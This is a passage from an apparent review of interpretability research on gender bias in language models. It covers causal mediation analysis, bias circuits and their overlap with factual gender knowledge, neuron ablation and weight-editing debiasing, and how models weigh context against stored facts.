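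The attention results were similar in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict the next word, where a few heads again had most of the effect. Results for BERT and similar models were mixed. These models fill in masked words and give no direct probability for a continuation of several tokens, so the researchers tried six ways of calculating one. The total effect for BERT-large on Winobias ranged from 0.303 to 0.950 depending on the method. The neuron results varied too, and in Transformer-XL the effects rose over the first third of the layers. Studies of other models also disagree about where the heads are. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that most studies place them in the final layers, while *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) found them throughout Llama-7B.

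### Synergy between neurons

A set of components is synergistic if changing them together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Attention heads showed almost no synergy, so the claim of synergy is based on the neurons. On Winobias, the sum of the heads' separate indirect effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. Vig and colleagues conclude that the heads work mostly independently and capture different aspects of the bias.

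| Indirect effect on Professions | Distilled | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate effects | 6.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| All neurons together | 130.9 | 112.3 | 116.0 | 96.9 | 225.2 |

In GPT-2 small, the neurons' joint effect is 28 times the sum of their separate effects. Much of this gap probably comes from measuring bias as a ratio. Suppose each of 100 neurons raises the ratio of "he" to "she" by 5%, regardless of the others. Their separate effects sum to 5, but together they multiply the ratio by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131.5, an effect of 130.5. These neurons don't interact, since each adds a fixed amount to the logit difference. This problem doesn't arise for the heads because their effects are small, and the combined effect of small percentage changes is close to their sum.

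The natural logarithm of one plus the joint effect is 4.7 for GPT-2 small, close to the 4.0 sum of the individual neurons' effects, and between 4.6 and 5.4 for the other models. The comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over prompts. It may also hide some real interaction between neurons. Changing an early neuron alters later ones, so the sum counts part of the same influence more than once and should exceed the joint effect if the effects were additive.

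Yan and colleagues also found strongly non-linear effects for neurons but not for heads. Their measure grew almost exponentially with the number of neurons they selected, as it would if each neuron added to the logit difference. On a logarithmic scale, even their effect of 8,655 is only about twice the total effect. Repeating the comparison with logit differences would show how much synergy between neurons remains.

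### Decomposing the total effect

The third claim is that gender bias is decomposable, meaning that

total effect ≈ direct effect + indirect effect

In a linear system, the total effect always equals the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but Pearl shows that this can fail in other systems. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect, because holding aspirin at its untreated level of zero stops the drug from working. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the total effect of treatment is a cure.

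The direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect if the mediator changes the outcome by the same amount with and without the treatment. Vig and colleagues checked this for every attention head and every Winobias sentence by comparing the head's effect when the pronoun was "she" with its effect when it was "he". The fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of zero, and explained 78% of the variance, so the heads nearly meet this condition on average, with some scatter. A single head has little influence, so this is less surprising than it would be for a large part of the network, but the decomposition also held when the researchers changed all the heads at once.

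In every model except the distilled one, the joint indirect effect through attention was larger than the direct effect, so most of the pronoun's influence depends on where the heads attend. The rest may come from the pronoun itself, for instance if "he" makes "was caring" less likely whoever the sentence is about.

The neuron experiments cannot test the claim, because changing all the neurons at the profession's position has the same effect as changing the word. The indirect effect therefore equals the total effect, and the direct effect is zero by definition.

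### What debiasing changes inside the model

Mediation analysis can also compare a model before and after an attempt to remove its bias. Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, tried two methods on GPT-2 small. One, counterfactual data augmentation, continues training on text with the genders swapped, so that "her study" becomes "his study". The other increases dropout, the random disabling of parts of the network during training, to weaken associations between words. Jeoung and Diesner also fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset.

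| GPT-2 small | Total effect | After fine-tuning on Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 2.865 | 0.122 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 2.046 | 0.116 |
| Dropout | 1.858 | 0.092 |

Augmentation lowered the total effect by 29%, and dropout lowered it by 35%. The neurons that changed most were in the embedding and the first layer, and Jeoung and Diesner recommend that future debiasing work focus there. But these neurons had the largest effects to begin with, partly for the design reasons already mentioned, so they had the most room to change.

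Fine-tuning lowered the total effect by 96%, which Jeoung and Diesner interpret as a further reduction in bias. Another explanation is that the model lost some of its ability to choose pronouns. A model that no longer connects "man" with "he" would have a total effect close to zero without having become fairer. The fine-tuned model's total effect of 0.122 is about the same as the 0.12 that Vig and colleagues measured in an untrained network, although the two studies used different templates. Telling these explanations apart would require a separate check of the total effect after "man" and "woman."

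The layers containing the most influential attention heads also changed. These heads were in layer 0 of the original model, in layers 1 and 5 after augmentation, and in layer 10 after fine-tuning on Jigsaw. This part of the study relies on the top three heads and two example prompts. Its layer 0 result for the original model also conflicts with the earlier finding that the top heads in GPT-2 small are in layers 4 and 5.

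The numbers also warrant some caution. The baseline of 2.865 is far below the 112.3 Vig and colleagues report for the same model, and using four templates instead of 17 seems unlikely to explain all the difference. The baseline is also lower than both figures Jeoung and Diesner give for its parts, 3.964 for male professions and 30.227 for female ones, so it can't be an ordinary average of them.

Debiasing did not always reduce bias on other measures. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers the more stereotypical of two sentences, augmentation lowered the score from 56.9% to 55.0%, but dropout raised it to 57.6%. On a test of whether the model's representations link male and female names with subjects such as mathematics and the arts, the original GPT-2 showed almost no association, but both methods produced a strong one. Jeoung and Diesner point out that the methods target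 pronouns while this test uses names. They advise against relying on a single measure.

### Templates, pronouns and missing connections

The wording of a template also affects how biased a model appears. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun, 2022) examined the same 17 templates. In GPT-2 small, the average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" was 0.164. Replacing the profession with "person" only reduced the gap to 0.126, which means that much of it reflects a general preference for "he" in these sentences. The gap also varied widely by template, from 0.006 for "wanted that" to 0.266 for "drove because". With longer prompts adapted from Wikipedia, the average gap was only 0.060.

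The total effect is less exposed to this problem than the raw gap. It compares two prompts with the same template, so a preference for "he" that multiplies both ratios equally cancels out. The templates can still influence which components appear important, and Vig and colleagues average over all 17. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022), 13 of 40 slightly reworded templates changed the verdict on whether a model was biased, or in which direction.

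The bias measure also allows only two genders. To partly address this, Vig and colleagues replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The total effects were much smaller, between 7.5 and 12.5 for the four models from distilled to large. The shorter conference version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), reports that only about 30 of the 100 most influential neurons in GPT-2 small were in the embedding and first layer. The researchers take this as evidence that the model has no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. However, "they" is ambiguous. In "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", it probably refers to other people, and the measure cannot separate this plural use from the singular. All the experiments were in English.

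Finally, this kind of mediation analysis measures the effect of each component but doesn't identify the connections between them. It doesn't show whether L5H10 uses the output of an earlier head, or how the neurons at "nurse" influence the choice of pronoun several words later. Pearl had already defined effects along particular paths, measured by letting a change pass through some connections while blocking others. Vig and colleagues left such paths to future work, and later studies of gender bias have looked for circuits that include the connections between components. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses the original approach, applying it layer by layer to models that process both images and text.

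## Gender-bias circuits and their overlap with gender knowledge

To continue "The nurse said that" with "she", a language model has to register a gender association at "nurse", carry it to the end of the prompt and use it to favor "she" over "he". Studies since Vig and colleagues have explained parts of this process. They have also found that the components that link nurses with "she" are largely the same as those that link sisters with "she", so removing the stereotype can damage the model's knowledge of what gendered words mean.

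### Three searches for biased attention heads

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) asked which of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small bring gender bias to the last token, where the model chooses the next word. They combined the 17 templates from Vig and colleagues with 299 professions and used the same kind of counterfactual prompt, with "man" or "woman" in place of the profession. They then compared three ways of selecting heads.

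The first was causal mediation analysis, which tests one head at a time. The researchers patched each head's whole output at the last token and kept the ten heads with the largest average indirect effects.

Automated circuit discovery (ACDC), a method from Conmy and colleagues (2023), prunes the model's graph edge by edge, much as Yao and colleagues did for facts. It replaces each edge's signal with the one from the counterfactual run rather than with zero, and deletes the edge if the preference between the pronouns barely changes.

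The third method, DiffMask+, is their own and searches for the best set of heads. Ranking heads separately ignores how they combine, but testing every combination is impractical because there are more than 700 trillion ways to choose ten heads out of 144. DiffMask+ instead gives each head an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. During training, it randomly replaces head outputs with their counterfactual versions, more so for heads with higher weights. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to change the pronoun preference as much as possible while selecting few heads and disturbing the model's other predictions as little as possible. DiffMask+ learns one mask for all the prompts, unlike the earlier DiffMask, which computed a separate mask for each input.

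Five of the top ten heads were the same for all three methods, and most of the selected heads were in the last four of the 12 layers. DiffMask+ selected four heads that the other two methods did not, perhaps because only it penalises changes to other predictions. The agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the search method. It could still depend on the prompts and counterfactuals, which all three methods shared.

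Vig and colleagues had found the most influential heads of the same model in layers 4 and 5. Chintam and colleagues attribute the difference to the datasets, and the designs differ in three ways that could produce it. In the earlier experiment, the sentence already contained the pronoun and the model judged a continuation, while in the later one the model had to choose the pronoun. The earlier experiment also measured attention from the pronoun, not activity at the last token. It changed only where a head attends, whereas Chintam and colleagues replaced the head's whole output. If a late head always attends to the profession and copies its gender association, its attention is the same for "nurse" and "man", so changing only its attention would have no effect, but replacing its output would have a large one. Both sets of heads may therefore be correct for their own task.

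### Fine-tuning the selected heads

If these heads carry the bias, retraining them alone might reduce it with little compute. Chintam and colleagues fine-tuned different parts of GPT-2 small on natural sentences from the BUG dataset, using a version with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The table shows the average improvement over the original model in percent, so negative numbers mean the model got worse.

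| Part fine-tuned | CrowS-Pairs | Winobias | Professions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −1.4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −44.2 |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 | −12.6 |
| Ten random heads | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | −17.0 |
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | −16.6 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 | −17.5 |

On CrowS-Pairs, only retraining the selected heads produced a significant improvement. Retraining the heads selected by DiffMask+ lowered the share of sentence pairs in which the model gave the stereotypical sentence a higher probability from 0.58 to 0.55. On Winobias, retraining the selected heads made no significant difference, but retraining the whole model or the last four attention layers worked better.

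Chintam and colleagues emphasise that narrow fine-tuning does less harm to general language modelling than retraining the whole model, and the difference was large. But the choice of heads did not affect this harm, since fine-tuning ten random heads raised perplexity by about as much as fine-tuning ten selected ones. Fine-tuning the last four attention layers did the least damage, although they contain 48 heads. Selecting heads therefore helped only slightly, and on only one measure of bias.

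The study also included a rare early check on gender knowledge. One part of the BLiMP grammar test measures whether a model prefers pronouns that agree in gender with the word they refer to. Scores on it stayed within 0.2% of the original after the researchers fine-tuned the selected heads. This is encouraging, but such mild fine-tuning would probably have left most abilities intact.

### From the profession to the pronoun

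The late heads can only pass on what earlier layers have written. To find where the association first appears, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using 1,000 sentences about occupations. They measured bias as

bias = |P(he) − P(she)|

and added noise to the embeddings, which lowered this gap by 0.229 in GPT-2 XL and 0.354 in GPT-J. They then restored clean activations and measured how much of the gap returned. MLPs in the lowest layers had a strong effect at the last token of the occupation, and attention in the highest layers had a strong effect at the last word of the prompt. Holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values removed the effect of the low layers. The pattern matches the one Meng and colleagues found for facts, with "nurse" in the role of the subject, although GPT-2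 XL also relied on some high MLP layers, such as layer 35.

One weakness is the measure, the difference in probability between "he" and "she", which shrinks whenever both become unlikely. Cai and colleagues add noise to every token of the sentence, including those that make a pronoun likely. Some of the effect at the last word may therefore come from making a pronoun likely again rather than from restoring information about its gender.

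Prakash and Lee (2024), in *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by comparing professions with one another in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They saved MLP outputs from prompts about a wrestler and a nanny. In prompts about other professions, they then replaced the MLP outputs at the profession token with those saved for the wrestler or the nanny, whichever had the opposite stereotype. Replacing the outputs of layers 1 to 5 reversed the model's preference between "he" and "she" in 75% of cases in Llama-3 and 73% in Mistral, but in fewer cases in Llama-2. Some failures occurred because the profession had more than one token. For example, "entrepreneur" has three, and patching all of them reversed the preference.

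The patched models usually switched pronouns in longer text as well. After "The architect yelled that", the original Llama-3 wrote about a man threatening to kill himself, and the patched model wrote "she is a thief". The patch may have changed more than the gender association. In samples of 20 texts, the profession was still recognisable in 40% from Llama-3, 55% from Mistral and 75% from Llama-2. The lower-layer MLP outputs probably carry much of the model's information about a profession, including its gender association.

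Prakash and Lee next looked for heads that copy the association to later tokens. Patching up to 100 of the highest-ranked heads never reversed the preference. They then patched the full attention output of every layer up to layer 20 that contained one of the top 90 heads, an average of 15 layers in Llama-3 and 18 in the other two models. This reversed the preference in 80% of cases in Llama-3 and about 70% in Llama-2. In Mistral, it did so in fewer than half of cases until they included layers up to 25. Attention had to do the copying, so the more informative result is that no small group of heads was enough to reverse the preference in these models.

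By layer 20 in Llama-3 and layer 22 in Llama-2 and Mistral, projecting the residual stream at the last token onto the vocabulary gave the stereotypical pronoun the higher score in more than 70% of cases. The MLPs from layer 21 upwards may strengthen this preference but rarely determine it, since replacing all of them at that token reversed the final preference in 7% of cases in Llama-3, 3% in Mistral and none in Llama-2.

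Together, the studies suggest the following path.

| Step | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Low MLP layers add a gender association at the profession | Patching by Prakash and Lee, tracing by Cai and colleagues | Direct |
| Attention carries it to the last token | Patching of single heads in GPT-2 small and of whole layers in larger models | Direct for attention in general, weak for particular heads in larger models |
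| MLPs at the last token combine it with the grammar of the sentence | A single prompt about washing dishes | Indirect for professions |
| The highest MLP layers strengthen the preference | Projections onto the vocabulary | Indirect, though patching shows that these layers seldom reverse the preference |

The prompt in the third row is "Washing the dishes is the duty of the", which Llama-3 tends to complete with "wife". When Prakash and Lee replaced the layer 1 MLP output at "dishes" with the one for "road", the model's top predictions included words such as "residents" and "municipality". With the output for "car", the top predictions included "owner" and "man". Without the final "the", the model favoured "woman" over "wife", and patching the MLPs of layers 4 to 15 at the last token brought "wife" back into the top ten. So the association with women seems to form at "dishes", and later MLPs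 seem to promote a word that fits the grammar.

The connection between the first two steps also needs a direct test, such as patching only the path from the low MLPs to the late heads within one model and checking whether the preference reverses. The ACDC circuit for GPT-2 small contains such connections, but Chintam and colleagues focus on its heads.

### Stability and cost of bias edges

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, ranked the connections themselves in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama-2. A typical prompt was "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded", and the corrupted version replaced "doctor" with "broadcaster", for which the models showed little gender preference. Llama-2 has about 1.6 million edges, too many to patch one by one, so they used edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward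 pass. For an edge from node u to node v, the estimate is

score(u, v) = [z′(u) − z(u)] · ∂L/∂z(v)

Here z(u) is the output of u on the clean prompt, z′(u) is its output on the corrupted prompt, and L is the measure of bias. The derivative measures how sensitive L is to the input of v, so the product estimates how much L would change if the edge carried the corrupted signal.

The important edges clustered mainly in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 small, and in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31 of Llama-2. This is consistent with the late heads found by Chintam and colleagues, who patched only the last token, because EAP also includes the early processing of the profession.

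Chandna and colleagues conclude that a few edges encode the bias, but their ablation results don't support this well. They measured bias as the total probability of masculine words (or feminine ones, for female-biased prompts) among the ten most likely next words. To reduce this total by 90%, they had to remove about 40% of the edges in GPT-2 small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 large. Almost any serious damage to the model would also reduce it.

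The edges for gender bias were fairly stable across sentences. Many of the same edges mattered when everyone "praised" the doctor for a miracle, but this is a mild test because the two sentences have the same structure. The edges for nationality bias had little in common with those for gender, and they changed much more when the researchers added "As expected" to the start of a sentence. Fine-tuning on Shakespeare, which has nothing to do with nationality, also changed which edges mattered for nationality bias. Chandna and colleagues show no corresponding result for gender.

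To see how much removing the bias would harm the models' other abilities, they replaced the signals on the top-ranked edges with corrupted ones and tested the models on two unrelated tasks. The table gives the relative changes for the "scolded" sentence.

| Model | Edges replaced | Gender bias | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | Recognising names of people and places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
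| GPT-2 small | 400 | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 1,000 | −2.9% | −6.4% | −0.2% |
| Llama-2 | 3,000 | −28.8% | −5.7% | −6.3% |

GPT-2 small lost about a fifth of its bias with little other loss, while GPT-2 large lost more of its ability to judge grammar than of its bias. Chandna and colleagues infer that the bias edges also serve other tasks. Replacing equal numbers of random edges would show how much of the loss comes from these particular edges rather than from disturbing the model at all.

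### Circuits for facts and stereotypes

Neither of these tasks tests what a model knows about gender, the ability most at risk. For *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) built a dataset of 91,490 prompts that tests both this knowledge and gender bias, and they used 6,992 of them. The prompts vary both the subject and the kind of word the model has to predict. "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't" both call for a pronoun, but the first depends on factual gender and the second on a stereotype. Other prompts ask for the gender itself, as in "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:".

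Some prompts use names, such as "Mary is nice, isn't". The names come from Mathwin and colleagues (2023), who identified a preliminary circuit in GPT-2 small for predicting gendered pronouns. Veloso and Schütze count names as factual gender, but acknowledge that a name may not match a person's gender.

They looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B with EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP by Hanna and colleagues that uses integrated gradients. Let z be the token embeddings of the clean prompt and z′ those of the corrupted one. The score of an edge is

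score(u, v) = [z′(u) − z(u)] · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂z(v), summing over k from 1 to m.

Ordinary EAP uses the slope of L at a single point, while EAP-IG averages the slope over m points along the path from the corrupted to the clean prompt. Veloso and Schütze used m = 5.

A simple example shows why this helps. Suppose L equals an input x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. The input is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so corrupting it lowers L by 1. The slope at x = 3 is zero, so EAP would estimate no effect. EAP-IG measures the slope at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The first slope is 1 and the others are 0, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.2 × (0 − 3) = −0.6. This is smaller than the true change of −1, but EAP-IG does detect that the edge has an effect.

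For each type of prompt, Veloso and Schütze added edges in steps of 10,000, starting with the highest-scoring ones, until the circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour. They then ran each circuit on the other types of prompt. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits for factual nouns, such as "sister", and for stereotyped subjects, such as "nurse".

| Model and prompts | Circuit for factual nouns | Circuit for stereotyped subjects |
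|---|---|---|
| Llama, pronoun for a factual noun | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Llama, pronoun for a stereotyped subject | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Llama, gender of a factual noun | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama, gender of a stereotyped subject | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Olmo, pronoun for a factual noun | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Olmo, pronoun for a stereotyped subject | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| Olmo, gender of a factual noun | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Olmo, gender of a stereotyped subject | 0.70 | 0.79 |

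The stereotype circuits handled factual nouns about as well as the circuits for those nouns did. In Llama, the circuit for the gender of stereotyped subjects reached a faithfulness of 1.00 on prompts that ask for the gender of a pronoun, compared with 0.91 for that task's own circuit. Veloso and Schütze explain that this can happen because the search stops at the smallest circuit that is good enough, which may not be the best one. The factual circuits recovered most of the behaviour on stereotyped subjects, but always less than the stereotype circuits did, so stereotypes may depend on some components that factual gender does not.

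Veloso and Schütze conclude that the two kinds of gender are severely entangled. The results fit that conclusion, but three features of the design would produce some overlap anyway.

First, both circuits have to produce the same words, so both need components that raise the score of a word such as "she", whatever the reason for favoring it. In Llama, circuits overlapped more when they shared an output than when they shared a stereotype. The two pronoun circuits had an edge overlap of 0.46 (shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit), and the two gender circuits had an overlap of 0.42. The overlap was only 0.11 for the two stereotype circuits, which predict different words.

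The corrupted prompts also mix stereotypical and factual gender. For a stereotypically female subject, the corrupted version uses "male" or another word with a factual gender. The search therefore traces the difference between a stereotype and a fact, and may pick up components that process only the fact. Prakash and Lee avoided this by swapping one stereotyped profession for another.

Circuit size may also matter. The circuit that scored 1.00 on another task had an overlap of only 0.08 with that task's own circuit. This would make sense if the first circuit were much larger. For example, a circuit of 10,000 edges that lies entirely within one of 125,000 has an overlap of 0.08 with it. A large circuit can succeed on other tasks because it contains so much of the model. Comparing circuits of equal size would remove this advantage.

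### What neuron ablation removes

The overlap matters in practice because several studies have tried to reduce bias by switching off neurons. Veloso and Schütze tested this approach using the integrated-gradients method that Dai and colleagues had used to find knowledge neurons. They selected the MLP neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers about gender and set the top 10 or 50 to zero.

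They tested the result on GKnow and two other benchmarks. StereoSet offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated completion for each sentence. DiFair has sentences without gender cues, where a fair model should favour neither gender, and sentences with cues, where it should favour the gender indicated. The table shows the effect of removing 50 neurons. The first three rows give the percentage of prompts on which the model preferred the expected or stereotypical word, and the last two give the gap between the probabilities of masculine and feminine words, in percentage points.

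| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Olmo before | Olmo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GKnow, stereotyped prompts | 78.8 | 52.5 | 77.5 | 66.3 |
| GKnow, factual prompts | 100.0 | 89.6 | 98.9 | 93.4 |
| StereoSet | 65.4 | 60.6 | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| DiFair, no gender cue | 6.5 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| DiFair, gender cue | 45.6 | 15.3 | 48.3 | 26.7 |

The ablation reduced bias on the stereotyped prompts, StereoSet and the DiFair sentences without cues, but the other two rows show that it also did harm. In Llama, the gap on DiFair fell by 66% both in sentences without cues, where it indicates bias, and in sentences with cues, where it indicates knowledge. The ablation weakened the model's use of gender in general, which would have looked like successful debiasing on a benchmark that only had sentences without cues.

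The probabilities on GKnow suggest that the reduction in bias was also smaller than it looks. Veloso and Schütze included a third, neutral option ("they" or "person"), whose probability rose from 3.4% to 29.2% on the stereotyped prompts for Llama. The stereotypical word still had 66% of the probability shared by the two gendered words, down from 70%. On factual prompts, the correct gendered word's share fell from 93% to 87%. When Llama no longer gave the expected word on a factual prompt, it gave the neutral option about half the time, which is not necessarily a gender error, since "they" can refer to a sister.

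Removing random neurons had almost no effect, so the damage came from removing these neurons in particular. The amount of damage depended on the removal method. In Olmo, setting the 50 neurons to their average instead of zero reduced correct preferences on factual prompts from 98.9% to 73.1%, a larger drop than on stereotyped prompts.

Stereotyped and factual gender are hard to separate at the level of individual neurons because some neurons contribute to both. One neuron in layer 29 of Olmo promotes "her" and "she" and suppresses "he" and "his". It was among the top neurons for pronouns after names, factually gendered nouns and stereotyped subjects. Removing a neuron like this weakens the choice of pronoun whatever the source of the gender information.

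Veloso and Schütze also tried removing only neurons specific to the stereotyped prompts. Removing 50 of them from Llama didn't lower accuracy on factual prompts, but it didn't reduce the bias either. The average probability of the stereotypical word rose slightly, from 67.7% to 68.0%, so these neurons contributed almost nothing to the bias.

### Removing bias but keeping gender knowledge

Other researchers report that they can reduce stereotypes while preserving factual gender information. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) use probes to find the stereotypical and factual gender signals in a model's representations, then remove only the stereotypical one. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil have since developed DAMA (Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation), which changes MLP weights with a linear projection. They designed a 2025 version to remove stereotypes and keep factual gender information.

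These claims need not conflict with GKnow, because two signals can pass through the same neurons and edges but point in different directions. Suppose that a vector's support for "she" is the sum of its two entries, and that "woman" produces (1, 0) and "nurse" produces (0.6, 0.8).

| Intervention | Support for "she" after "woman" | Support for "she" after "nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.4 |
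| Remove the component that writes the vector | 0 | 0 |
| Remove only the second entry | 1 | 0.6 |

Removing the whole component destroys both the factual gender signal and the stereotype, as neuron ablation tends to do. A projection can keep the factual signal, but some of the stereotype then remains because the two directions overlap. Circuits and ablations of whole neurons don't measure this overlap, which determines how well projection can work. Testing the projection methods on both kinds of GKnow prompt would therefore be informative.

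Marks and colleagues (2025) offer another finer-grained approach, sparse feature circuits, which are made of features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break an activation into a small number of more interpretable parts. If a model has separate features for the stereotype that nurses are female and the fact that sisters are female, researchers could remove the first and keep the second. The main demonstration doesn't test this, because it removes gender information in general from a classifier that should predict people's professions without it.

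Editing the weights is a further option. Cai and colleagues adapted the editing methods of Meng and colleagues to change the low MLP layers for all 299 professions at once. Let the columns of E be the keys for the professions and those of V* the values that would make "he" and "she" equally likely. Let P contain keys from ordinary text, whose values should stay the same. The edit to the original matrix W is

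Δ = (V* − WE)Eᵀ (EEᵀ + PPᵀ)⁻¹

This edit is a least-squares compromise, while ROME forces a single new association to hold exactly. In five models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, Cai and colleagues report that the edit reduced the gap between "he" and "she" by 71.4% on average, but the average in their results table is about 59%, with reductions of 47% to 76% on individual tests. Either figure is a large reduction, and scores on seven tests of reasoning and general knowledge hardly changed.

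The edit also worked best where causal tracing had located the bias. In GPT-J, the average gap on the Professions prompts was 23.4 percentage points before editing. It fell to 7.5 when Cai and colleagues edited layers 3 to 8, to 12.8 with layers 13 to 18, and only to 23.1 with layers 21 to 26. A late edit at the profession may fail because attention has already copied the association to later tokens. Other methods did not always work, even in the right layers. When Prakash and Lee fine-tuned the low MLP layers of Llama-3 on sentences with the genders swapped, the model still preferred the stereotypical pronoun on 99% of profession prompts. Fine-tuning 100 attention heads lowered this to 65%.

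None of the seven ability tests used by Cai and colleagues measures knowledge of factual gender. The term PPᵀ should protect words like "sister" to the extent that their keys differ from those of the professions. But the low MLP layers might represent "nurse" and "sister" similarly, in which case the edit would weaken both words' gender associations without changing the seven scores.

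## When context, stored facts and stereotypes compete

A prompt can support more than one answer. If it contains the statement that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about the capital, copying from the text gives "London" and recall from the weights gives "Warsaw". A technician can also be called "they" in a text although the model associates technicians with "he". Most of the studies so far chose prompts that isolate one mechanism. Conflicting prompts show how a model combines several mechanisms, and whether a component keeps its role when other components promote a different answer.

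### Contradicting a known fact

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired each country with the capitals of all the others, which gave 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland. Pythia-1.4b answered with the city stated in the prompt in 26% of cases and with the capital it had stored from training in 43%.

The choice between the stored capital and the city given in the context depended on how often the names occur in the training text. Models gave the stored capital more often for common countries, and they gave the city from the context more often when it was rare, such as Palikir, than when it was common, such as Beijing. As model size increased, models relied more on stored answers, first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones.

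Yu and colleagues looked for the heads that influence which city the model answers with by projecting each head's output onto the logits of the two cities. They selected heads using 200 prompts, then rescaled those heads' value vectors on the full set. In Pythia-1.4b, multiplying the values of one "memory head" (head 7 in layer 15) by −0.7 raised the share of stated answers from 26% to 86% and lowered the share of stored ones from 43% to 4%. It also removed the effect of frequency. Because a negative factor reverses the head's output, this result shows that the head can determine the answer but doesn't measure how much it normally contributes. Strengthening the same head raised the share of stored answers only to 50%.

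The memory head's weights mostly promote geographical words, and the head doesn't handle stored facts in general. The same rescaling failed on CounterFact, which covers many topics. It made both the stated and the true answers rarer and invalid answers more common.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used CounterFact to build 10,000 prompts that contradict a fact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the stated answer (Google) a higher probability than the true one (Apple) in 96% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B did so in 70%. "Redefine" invites the stated answer, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. The true answer won more often when the two answers were similar in meaning.

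In GPT-2 small, several late heads attend to "Google" and copy it. Lv and colleagues found that one of them, L10H0, also passes on a country's name when the model recalls its capital, so a single head may take part in both copying and recall. Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, supply about 70% of the attention heads' total contribution in favour of "Apple". They do this by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit, not by reading "Apple" from the subject. Removing both heads reduced the share of cases in which the true answer scored higher than the stated one from 4.1% to 0.7%. Multiplying their attention to the stated answer by five raised the share to 50%.

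Ortu and colleagues describe this as strengthening factual recall, but the heads suppress copying rather than promote the fact. If the fact wins whenever "Apple" is more probable than "Google", as in the 96% figure, then making "Google" less probable is enough, even if "Apple" doesn't become the model's top answer.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the behavioural part of Yu's study on 31 models and added five other relations, such as who wrote a book. Larger models again gave the stored answer more often (a rank correlation of 0.53 with model size). This is partly because some smaller models have not stored the facts. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the books' authors even without a conflict, so they had no stored answer to give. The country's frequency had a clear effect in 17 of the 31 models but none in Qwen3-14B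 or Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on much more text may store even rare facts firmly. Their frequency estimates come from general word counts, which may also be a poor match for these models' training data.

Other results depended heavily on the set-up. Changing only the wording of the question shifted the rate of stored answers by up to 95 percentage points. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate of stated answers in Pythia-2.8b from 29% to 93% but lowered it in some other models. Further training after the main training phase made Qwen3 models rely less on stored answers and Ministral-3 Instruct models rely on them more. Fouilhé and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found that heads favouring the stored or the stated answer can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. A label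 such as "memory head" may therefore hold only for the prompts researchers used to identify the head.

### Weighing a text against word-pair statistics

In a sufficiently simple model, one can calculate how the two sources of evidence combine. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, analysed a transformer with two attention layers. Its induction head copies from the text, and its feed-forward layer stores how often one word follows another in training. Let q be the last token, π(v | q) the probability in training that v follows q, f(v) the number of times v has followed q in the text, and F the total number of tokens that have followed q there. Apart from a small correction for texts that begin with q, the logit of v is

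score(v) ≈ ln π(v | q) + τ f(v) / F

The feed-forward layer supplies the logarithm. The induction head attends equally to all the tokens that followed q, so each candidate gets a share of the head's output, and τ is the strength of that output.

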